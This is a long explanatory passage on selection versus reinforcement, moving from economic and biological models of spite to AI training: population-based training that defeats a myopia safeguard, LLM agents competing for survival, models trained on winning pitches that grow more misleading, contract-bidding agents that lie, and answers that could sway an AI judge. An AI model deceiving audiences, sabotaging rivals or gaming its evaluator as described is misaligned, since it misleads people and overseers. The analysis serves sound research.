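The firm that moves from 4 to 5 loses 1 in profit, but its rival loses 4. The first firm is now the more profitable of the two, so the other copies it. The same happens when one firm moves from 5 to 6. Once both produce 6 units, the price has fallen to the cost of production, which is zero here, and output stops rising. A firm that cut its output back to 5 would raise the price to 1 and earn 5, but its rival would earn 6 and so would not copy the cut.

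Both firms get the same price for each unit, so the firm that sells more makes more profit as long as the price is above cost. A firm that copies the leader never learns that larger outputs drive down the price for both. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proved that imitation leads identical firms to this outcome, which economists call Walrasian or perfectly competitive. Customers benefit greatly, but the firms would have earned 18 each if they had agreed to produce 3 each.

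When there are more firms, they have less profit to lose from imitation. If thirty firms each maximised their own profit, they would produce about 11.6 units in total, and imitation could raise that only to 12.

Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used the same idea to challenge economist Milton Friedman's argument that surviving firms are, in effect, those that maximise profit. If firms are large enough to affect the price, one that gives up some profit can hurt its profit-maximising rivals more than itself and outlast them. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games, including contests for a prize and the use of shared resources such as fisheries.

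The result holds for identical firms, but Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that it fails if one firm's costs are even slightly lower. Suppose both firms produce 5 units, and one has no costs while the other pays 0.5 per unit. If the firm with no costs cuts its output to 4.5, the price rises to 2.5, and it earns 11.25 to its rival's 10. Because it is still ahead, its rival copies the cut, so output can drift down as well as up. When Apesteguia and colleagues ran the experiment with people, however, the competitive outcome still predicted the results well.

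### From behaviour to preferences

The firms in these examples have no aims and simply copy a number. In the indirect evolutionary approach, economists let selection act on preferences instead. Each player chooses whatever best serves its preferences, and selection then favours the players with the highest material payoffs, such as profits, regardless of what they were trying to achieve.

Suppose one of the same two firms wants the largest possible lead in profit over its rival, while the rival wants the most profit for itself. The lead is (q₁ − q₂) × (12 − q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and it is largest when q₁ is 6, whatever the rival does. If the rival knows the first firm will produce 6 units, its most profitable reply is 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The first firm earns more than the 16 it would have earned by aiming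 for profit, because the rival has cut its output from 4 units to 3. If the rival doesn't know and produces 4 as usual, the first firm earns 12 and the rival earns 8.

The outcome changes if the firms set prices. Suppose they make slightly different products, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two firms that want profit charge 4 and earn 32 each. A firm that wants a lead charges 3, and a rival that knows this cuts its own price to 3.75. In the table, "visible" means that the rival knows about the preference.

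| Game | Firm that wants a lead | Its rival | Each of two firms that want profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, preference visible | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Outputs, preference hidden | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Prices, preference visible | 29.3 | 28.1 | 32 |
| Prices, preference hidden | 30 | 28 | 32 |

A small population favours wanting a lead under a much wider range of conditions than a large one does. If these two firms are the whole population, selection compares the firm that wants a lead only with its rival, and it does better in every row. In a large population made up mostly of pairs of firms that want profit, selection compares it with those firms, and it does better only in the first row, where its reputation makes its rival retreat.

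Even in the first row, the preference can't take over a large population, because two firms that both want a lead produce 6 units each and earn nothing. If selection can also adjust how much weight firms give to each other's profits, it settles in this game on firms that maximise their own profit minus a third of their rival's. These firms produce 4.5 units and earn 13.5 each, less than the 16 they would each earn if they considered only their own profits.

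A firm with a fixed habit of producing 6 units would do just as well in the output game as a firm that wants a lead, so we can't distinguish a preference from a habit by success in that game. If the game changes and firms set prices instead, the firm that wants a lead works out that it should charge 3, while the firm with the habit has no basis for choosing a price.

In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) used Schaffer's definition of stability to study small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. They found that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that players who cared only about their own payoffs would accept.

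### Meeting kin and copies

All of this assumes that members meet at random. If members of the same type meet more often than they would by chance, a harmful type does much of its harm to its own members.

The output game shows how much this matters. Let many firms meet in pairs, each pair in a separate market, and let r be the relatedness between the two firms in a pair. If both produce q, a firm that produces slightly more changes its own profit by 12 − 3q for each extra unit and its partner's by −q. By Hamilton's rule, selection stops pushing output up or down when the first effect plus r times the second is zero:

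12 − 3q − r × q = 0, so q = 12/(3 + r)

| Population | r | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners are always copies | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Partners as related as siblings | ½ | 3.4 | 17.6 |
| Large, random pairs | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 firms, random pairs | −1/29 | 4.05 | 15.8 |
| 3 firms, random pairs | −½ | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| 2 firms | −1 | 6 | 0 |

Firms that always meet their own copies end up acting like a cartel, while firms in a population of two end up with no profit. With thirty firms, the outcome is already close to that of an infinitely large population. A slight tendency to meet relatives, with an r of just over 0.03, would cancel the remaining incentive to harm rivals.

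However, living among relatives doesn't always make animals less harmful to their neighbours. In the territory model of Patel and colleagues, animals whose young stay close to home have related neighbours, which should make them more considerate, but their young also compete with the neighbours' young for the same land. These two effects cancel exactly, so the best territory is the same size as if the young scattered at random.

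### Soft and hard selection

Biologists call selection soft when individuals compete for a fixed number of places, as in dependent truncation, and hard when they survive by meeting a fixed standard, as in independent truncation. Harming a rival can free a place only under soft selection.

Suppose there are many berry fields with two gatherers each and the same harvests as before. Under soft selection within each field, every field sends two copies to the next generation, split between its gatherers in proportion to their harvests. Trampling raises the slower gatherer's expected copies from 0.95 to 1.06. Under hard selection, each gatherer gets one copy for every ten berries it harvests, so trampling cuts the slower gatherer's expected copies from 1.0 to 0.9.

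Selection in real populations can be soft at one level and nearly hard at another. If all the fields compete together for a fixed total number of places, each gatherer has hundreds of rivals instead of one, and trampling a neighbour frees hardly any places for the trampler. The benefit of harming a rival therefore depends on how many individuals compete for the same places, which may be far more than the number that ever meet.

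Competition between groups can also work against harm. A field with a trampler produces 17 berries and a peaceful one produces 21. If more productive fields send out more copies, the peaceful fields gain at the expense of the others, even though tramplers win inside their own fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* recounts a similar argument by Darwin, who thought that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes. Biologists have disagreed ever since about how often selection between groups is strong enough to overcome selection within them.

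### Spite in nature

Clear cases of spite in animals are extremely rare. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* gives two reasons. First, the biologists Stuart West and Andy Gardner argued that harming others is seldom the best way to help one's relatives. Second, researchers can hardly ever rule out that the animal doing the harm benefits later.

Foster and colleagues list more than a dozen behaviours that researchers had called spiteful but that probably benefit the animal itself. Gulls kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them, which leaves their own chicks with fewer competitors. Vervet monkeys destroy food their competitors would have eaten. Male fig wasps fight for mates inside a fig, and they fight more fiercely when there are fewer males. This pattern fits the threshold for small populations, though Patel and colleagues regard the fighting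 as extreme selfishness unless the wasps spare their relatives.

The best candidates for true spite come from insects whose workers have little or no chance of breeding, so a worker can't be acting to benefit its own future offspring. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves more room for the queen's sons. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, compared with 0.15 to other workers' sons. In the red fire ant, workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. In both cases the workers target particular individuals, and neither case depends on a small population.

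A more recent model allows spite without such targeting. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals damage later generations' environment, whoever those generations are, while lowering their own fitness. The behaviour evolved even with 50 individuals in each local population. Individuals tend to live near their relatives, so the location of the damage may partly determine whether it harms relatives or non-relatives, as recognition does in fire ants.

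Hamilton pointed out that very small populations tend to die out before biologists can observe any spite that evolved in them. The rarity of spite in nature is therefore weaker evidence against the small-population effect than it seems. A population that somebody keeps at a fixed small size doesn't die out this way.

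## Being rewarded for winning and being copied for winning

A trainer can favour winning in two ways. Reinforcement uses the win as the reward in the inner loop, so each agent learns from its own games. Selection leaves the winner's weights unchanged and copies them over another agent's. Population-based training of game-playing agents uses both.

Reinforcement tends to strengthen the behaviours that help an agent win, whereas selection copies the whole agent. Suppose an agent is good at a racing game and also honks before every race. Because it honks before wins and losses alike, reinforcement doesn't consistently strengthen the habit over many races. But if the outer loop copies that agent, the honking spreads along with the driving. Selection also can only spread what some member of the population already does, while reinforcement can build up a new skill in a single agent.

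### When own payoff and relative payoff agree

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that gets x leaves its opponent with −x. Its relative payoff is therefore

x − (−x) = 2x

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's lead over its opponent is twice its own payoff. An agent that maximises its lead will therefore rank every move in the same order as one that maximises its payoff, even when outcomes are uncertain, because doubling every payoff also doubles every average. For example, if DeepMind had rewarded AlphaStar for the difference between the two players' results instead of for its own win or loss, every reward would have been twice as large, and with a plain gradient method, halving the learning rate would have cancelled the change.

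The same is true with more players. If N payoffs add up to zero and one agent gets x, the others average −x/(N − 1), so the agent's payoff relative to that average is x × N/(N − 1), or about 1.03x with 30 players. Only a grudge against a particular player would show in how an agent plays. In a three-player game, for example, the agent might give up one point to make its enemy lose two, even though the third player would gain three.

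We therefore can't learn whether an agent pursues its own payoff or its lead by watching more zero-sum games. We need a game in which maximizing its payoff and maximizing its lead require different actions. In the following example, each of two agents can either work or sabotage the other. The agent's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Rival works | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
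| **Agent sabotages** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Sabotaging instead of working lowers an agent's score by one point and its rival's by four, whatever the rival does. An agent maximizing its own score should therefore work, while an agent maximizing its lead should sabotage, because that improves its lead by three points.

If the trainer rewards each agent with its own points, reinforcement teaches both agents to work. But as in the berry field, an outer loop that copies whichever agent has more points will replace a worker with a saboteur. The outcome depends on whether the inner loop's pressure to work is stronger than the outer loop's pressure to sabotage.

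The trainer could also give +1 to the agent with more points and −1 to the other, which makes the game zero-sum. Two workers draw, and so do two saboteurs, so all of them get a reward of 0, although each saboteur has five points fewer than each worker. Reinforcement will now teach sabotage even without copying.

### A myopic learner that began to cooperate

Even when agents cannot harm each other, selection can favour behaviour that the inner loop never rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with population-based training.

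Krueger and colleagues were worried about systems such as news recommenders. A recommender that is scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. One safeguard is to make the learner myopic by training it only on its immediate reward, so that it gets no reward for changing how readers behave later. They asked whether adding an outer loop would undo this safeguard.

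Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to an agent's score in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. A myopic learner should still defect, because it ignores the next round. In this test the researchers want defection, and cooperation means the safeguard has failed.

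Each agent was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting. The inner loop used REINFORCE, a basic gradient method, and counted only the current reward. Population-based training with 20% truncation tuned the learning rate, ranking the agents by their reward in the last round of each interval.

The agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop, but large populations often did when it was added, even though the reward stayed the same. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that cooperation was more common in larger populations and with more frequent copying. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents, and more frequent copying gives the outer loop more chances to copy them.

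A little algebra shows why the two loops disagree. If an agent cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

The p term comes from having cooperated in the last round, and the −p/2 term is the loss from cooperating in this one. REINFORCE credits the current move only with the −p/2, so it pushes p down. The outer loop ranks agents by their whole reward, including the part that came from an earlier move, and this is higher on average for agents with a larger p.

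This works even if the outer loop copies after every round. Krueger and colleagues worked through the start of an example with five cooperating agents and no inner loop, in which agent 1 switches to defecting. The later rounds below follow from the reward table.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Other three | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | 0 each | Agent 1 overwrites agent 2 |
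| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | 0 each | Agent 2 overwrites agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | 0 each | A cooperator overwrites agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | 0 each | A cooperator overwrites agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | 0 each | A cooperator overwrites agent 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | 0 each | A cooperator overwrites agent 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 each | No change |

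A new defector ranks first for one round, because it benefits from the cooperation of the agent it replaced. After that it ranks below the cooperators, and the outer loop removes it.

The safeguard can also fail without selection. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used gradients to raise the total reward over each interval, and the agents again cooperated whenever the interval was longer than one round. They also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, without an outer loop. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point.

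A prediction task gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error in the next. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept predicting zero, while those under population-based training often moved away from it.

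An agent that is a single number can't represent a plan, so the cooperation didn't require any agent to want a future outcome. It is evidence about which agents the outer loop kept, not about their motives.

### The recommender test and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top of a reader's page, that type of reader became more interested in the topic. Readers who liked the top article also became more likely to return. Twenty recommenders each ran a separate copy of the site, and in half the runs the outer loop overwrote the least accurate ones every ten steps. The loop didn't adjust hyperparameters, so copying was the only difference from the baseline.

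Across 20 matched pairs of runs, copying made accuracy rise faster. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and made the site's mix of readers change faster. A single type of reader had typically taken over after a few hundred steps.

Part of this could be because better recommenders have more influence, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. The copied recommenders changed their readers less than the baseline ones did below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that copying can speed it up, but not how large the effect would be on a real site. The pattern also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of readers and on the mix changing faster than the readers' interests.

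Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent to arrive, which is a competitor, so cooperating no longer improves an agent's rank. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten that copied after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

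Before the swapping, no agent could affect another's score. Afterwards, each defection adds half a point to the agent's own score and takes a full point from the next agent's. That is harmless in a test where defection is the desired result, but elsewhere a trainer who rotates agents through shared environments may give them a way to lower each other's scores.

In the news simulation, context swapping made little difference to the drift when combined with copying, and it slowed learning in the baseline runs. Krueger and colleagues suggested that the copies of the site grow apart, so what a recommender learns from one set of readers can be wrong for the next.

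### Language-model agents that survive by rank

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies a population of 12 agents that run on the same language model but have different written strategies. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair can give any part of its units to the other, who receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, but a donor can see how the recipient treated its last partner, how that partner had behaved before, and one step further back.

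After the game, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and write their own, and this continues for ten generations. An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent receives in the last round of one of the two games.

The agents can change each other's scores, and the ranking works against generosity because a donor loses one unit for every two that a competitor gains. Giving can help an agent survive only if later donors treat it better because of its record.

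Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average and finished with far more units than groups of the other two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little improvement, and GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. In the best run for each model, the share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

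Cooperation didn't always develop among the Claude agents either. It developed in the three runs where first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, but not in the two where they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspected a threshold in initial giving, but five runs are too few to establish one.

In another version, a donor could instead spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With 12 agents, the punisher loses far more than its average rival, so by the threshold for small populations, selection gives agents little direct reason to punish. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%, and the Claude agents became richer than they had been without the option to punish.

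It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. The models could have drifted in those directions even if the survivors had been picked at random. Selection may have helped too, since in six generations of Claude's best run the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. This happened in two generations for GPT-4o.

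The experiment also can't show whether the agents were trying to outrank each other. They were instructed to maximise their own units and told that the best-performing half would survive, so an agent that keeps its units could be responding to either. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may play differently. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a more recent study in which gossip helped self-interested language-model agents keep cooperating in similar games.

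### Selection without strategy

The closest follow-up on selection, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), gave 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a task. They had no memory, got no feedback and were not told how the market paid, so they could not strategise.

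Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or piece of text, that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and a language model rewrote that survivor's prompt for a new agent.

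Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, without payments, to separate the effect of selection from any bias in the rewriting. In each round of this version, the program replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
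| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payments explain which agents survived. Under the fines, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy, and an agent with 37% accuracy loses 215 units a round on average, so it lasts about five rounds. Under the token charge, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. Agents that wrote less tended to survive but also to get the answer wrong, because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Selection for low cost therefore selected against accuracy, even though accuracy did not affect payments in that market.

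Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, though not by enough to rule out chance over ten runs, so some of the rise to 94% may have come from the rewriting. Final accuracy was still significantly higher under the fines than in the neutral version, but the difference in tokens between the two could have been chance.

An agent in these markets can't change another's balance. Bankruptcy depends on a fixed standard, and only the choice of parents depends on rank. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, the whole final population descended from a single one of the original 20 agents, which happened in none of the neutral runs. The agents didn't know that money existed, so they can't have been trying to make it and had no reason to cut corners, but selection still produced what looks like a population of corner-cutters.

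### Models trained on the messages that win

In *Moloch's Bargain* by El and Zou (2025), the competition changes a model's weights directly. A model writes two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, choose between them. El and Zou then train the model to make the winning pitch more likely. They do the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of each message.

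The table shows the results for text feedback. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
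| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report a 188.6% increase for Qwen's social media posts, which is accurate but starts from a low base. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rise from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, with almost no gain in win rate. For sales and elections, their abstract pairs gains from one model or training method with harms from another, so the matched figures in the table are a better guide.

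The improvement in persuasion seems solid. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The evidence on deception is weaker. El and Zou also tested a simulated audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography. In most tasks, the average gain in win rate was at least as large with this audience, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

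Both messages promoted the same product, candidate or story, and neither could alter the other, so a message could win only by appealing more to the audience, leaving no opportunity for spite. Training also gave credit to the whole winning message. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. If customers liked the rest of the pitch, training would have reinforced the invented detail too, much as copying an agent spreads its harmless habits. The study doesn't establish whether the model picked up invented details this way or invents them in order to win. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the increase comes from winning rather than from the extra training.

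Agents can also change without gradients or selection. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that competed for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions after studying how a contest had gone. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive. In contests with several turns, agents could directly damage a rival's chances by challenging its claims.

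Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment had only a single revision and no population, so it can't test that. The agents also didn't need competition to start lying. Before any revision, all six models made at least one false claim in 84% or more of single-turn sessions, even when nobody had given them permission to lie. Their only goal was to get the client to choose them, so they may have lied just as a means to that.

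### Rewards from tournaments between answers

Some 2026 methods build rank into the reward for a language model. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training a model on tasks such as planning a trip, where no program can check the answer. Usually, another language model acts as the judge and scores each answer. Once the trained model gets fairly good, most of its answers score between 0.8 and 0.9, and random variation in the judge's scores can be as large as the real differences in quality.

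ArenaRL has the model write eight answers to the same request, and a judge compares them in pairs. If there are N answers and the best has rank 0, each answer's reward is

r = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

With eight answers, the best gets a reward of 1, the next 0.86, and so on down to 0. A gradient method then makes the higher-ranked answers more likely and the lower-ranked ones less likely. Comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cut this to 14 by comparing seven of the answers with a reference answer, then using the results to seed a knockout tournament. In their test of tournament formats, the model trained this way won 32.5% of comparisons with reference travel plans, while the model trained by comparing every pair won 32.9%.

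In the main experiments, ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning was 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO, a standard method that compares each answer's score with the group's average. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% and 25.2%. Ranking may not explain the whole difference, because ArenaRL's judge also examined the model's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge saw only the final answers. The win rates for research reports exclude failed attempts, and the GRPO model produced a valid report only 17% of the time, compared with 99% for ArenaRL.

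*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new piece of reasoning with the best, middle and worst so far. A raw win rate would depend on what the reasoning was compared with, so the method estimates the reward with a Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Elo. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses group tournaments to train models on long reports.

These methods rank answers but don't select agents. The same weights produce all eight answers in ArenaRL, and the trainer discards the answers after the update. Their rewards add up to four however good or bad they are, so one answer's reward can rise only if another's falls. We therefore can't tell from the training whether the model aims to write good travel plans or just better ones than the alternatives.

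An answer might influence the judge's opinion of a competing answer, even though it can't edit that answer. For example, a travel plan could warn that cheaper plans usually leave out hotel taxes. If the judge believed the warning, the plan would move up without being any better, and the gradient would make such warnings more common.

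## When selection on winning sets an agent's internal rewards

An outer loop can select the rewards that agents learn from as well as the agents themselves. Each agent then has its own internal reward, which the inner loop uses during play as a stand-in for winning. When the outer loop copies an agent, the copy inherits this reward along with the original's skills. Because the reward is a short list of numbers, researchers can read it directly and see how selection has changed it.

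### Why a designer might reward something else

In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto asked where rewards come from. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, summarise their answer. The designer has a measure of success, F, and the agent has a reward, R, and these can be different. The best reward is the one that produces the most successful agents across the environments they might face:

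best R = the R that maximises the average of F(agent trained on R)

Singh, Lewis and Barto searched exhaustively through the possible rewards in a simple setting and found that the best one could differ from the designer's measure.

Suppose a designer judges a forager only by how many berries it gathers in one day. If the designer rewards it only for berries, the forager stays at the first bush it finds and gathers 10. If the designer also rewards it for visiting new bushes, it finds a bigger bush and gathers 25. A forager that already knew where the best bush was wouldn't need the extra reward, so the gap between the forager's reward, R, and the designer's measure, F, comes from the learner's limits.

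The idea of evolving rewards dates back to at least 1991, when Ackley and Littman gave simulated agents two networks. An inherited evaluation network produced the reward and stayed fixed during the agent's life, while an action network learned from that reward. Later researchers replaced exhaustive search with genetic programming, which evolves small programs that calculate the reward.

### Three goals in Pong

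Muszyński and colleagues searched for reward functions in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They divided the screen into three regions, one behind the opponent's paddle, one between the paddles, and one behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each region, which gives eight possible functions. At every time step, the agent received the value assigned to the region the ball was in.

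The search had three separate goals: to win the most points, to lose the most points, and to keep each rally going as long as possible. It started with three rewards and trained a network on each. After every further million steps of training, it tested the networks, removed the worst reward for each goal and added new ones until it had tried all eight. It then kept removing rewards until each goal had one left.

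The table gives averages over eight tests of 100,000 steps for networks trained on all the rewards.

| When the agent got a reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball behind the opponent (chosen for winning) | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| Never (chosen for losing) | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| Ball between the paddles or behind the opponent (chosen for long rallies) | 180 | 370 | 187 |
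| Ball between the paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| Ball behind the agent | 10 | 1,349 | 74 |
| Random play | 64 | 981 | 96 |

When agents were selected for losing, the search ended up giving them no reward. A network with no reward to learn from missed nearly every ball, so it lost about as many points as one rewarded for losing them. Selection had produced the right result without teaching the agent anything about the goal.

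The reward chosen for long rallies is also odd, because the agent receives it for getting the ball past the opponent, which ends the rally. On average it did no better than a reward for keeping the ball in play, and either could easily have been chosen. Someone who saw only the chosen reward might think the designer wanted a competitive agent.

These networks trained separately, so none could lower another's score.

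### Thirteen events in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, the agents competed with each other and the outer loop adjusted their rewards as they trained. A team scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it back to its own base while its own flag is safe there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg and colleagues trained the agents in teams of two on randomly generated maps.

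An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game, so a single reward for the final result gives little information about which actions helped. When the researchers trained an agent on wins and losses alone, it learned nothing. They therefore let each agent learn from 13 events during the game, with its own weight for each event. The table gives each weight's initial sign and the points that standard Quake III Arena, the game the researchers adapted, awards for the event.

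| Event | Starting sign | Standard points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
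| Opponent tags the agent while it doesn't | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

The researchers drew the starting size of the weights at random between 0.1 and 10. The agents never saw the list of events and had to work out what was happening from the pixels on their screens.

Each loop has its own objective. If w is the agent's table of weights, ρₜ is the event at step t, and φ stands for the agent's hyperparameters, the two objectives are

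J_inner = average of [w(ρ₀) + γ w(ρ₁) + γ² w(ρ₂) + …]

J_outer(w, φ) = probability that the agent's team wins

Both objectives average over maps, teammates and opponents. The inner loop adjusts the agent's network to raise J_inner, with w held fixed. The outer loop then searches for values of w and φ that make the resulting agent win more often.

The discount factor γ was 0.99, which made the inner loop short-sighted. An agent acted 15 times per second, so an event ten seconds away counted for about 22% of its full value and an event a minute away for about 0.01%. The outer loop counted the game's result in full, however long ago the agent had made the decisive move. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a similar mismatch let the outer loop favour cooperation that the inner loop discouraged. Here the mismatch was deliberate, and a good set of weights would make the short-sighted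 learner take actions whose benefits came minutes later.

### Matchmaking and copying

To set up a game, the trainer picked one of the 30 agents at random and then three others of similar skill. If P is the first agent's estimated chance of beating another agent, the other agent's weight in the draw was

exp(−(P − ½)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

An equally skilled agent had a weight of 1, and one that the first agent would beat 90% of the time had a weight of about 0.06. The trainer then split the four agents into teams at random. Agents learn more from close games than from predictable ones, and changing the teams kept agents from relying on one familiar partner.

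The outer loop periodically compared each agent with another drawn at random. It used their Elo ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so the gap between the teams is twice the gap between the agents. A lead of about 74 points per agent gives the higher-rated team a 70% chance of winning.

It isn't clear how far ahead the stronger agent had to be before the weaker one copied it. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote in their 2018 preprint that copying happened if an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would trigger copying in nearly every comparison, because the weaker agent's chance is always below 50%. The rule would then work like the binary tournament in ordinary population-based training. They may have meant that the stronger agent needed at least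 a 70% chance, in which case agents within 74 points of each other wouldn't copy. That rule would preserve more lineages and, like the t-test rule from 2017, wouldn't be strictly selection on rank.

The weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and hyperparameters. Each reward weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down, and most hyperparameters changed in the same way. About half of all copies would therefore keep all 13 reward weights unchanged. After a change, the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again, so the inner loop had time to train it on the new rewards. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

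Capture the Flag meets all three conditions for comparison with an evolving population. The outer loop copied agents because of their ratings, agents could lower each other's ratings by winning, and copies inherited both the behaviour and the internal rewards that shaped it.

### How the rewards changed

Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture the flag both doubled.

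The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed their teammates, but they mostly stopped doing this later. Towards the end they defended their own base more often, which Jaderberg and colleagues connected with the heavier penalty for opponents' captures.

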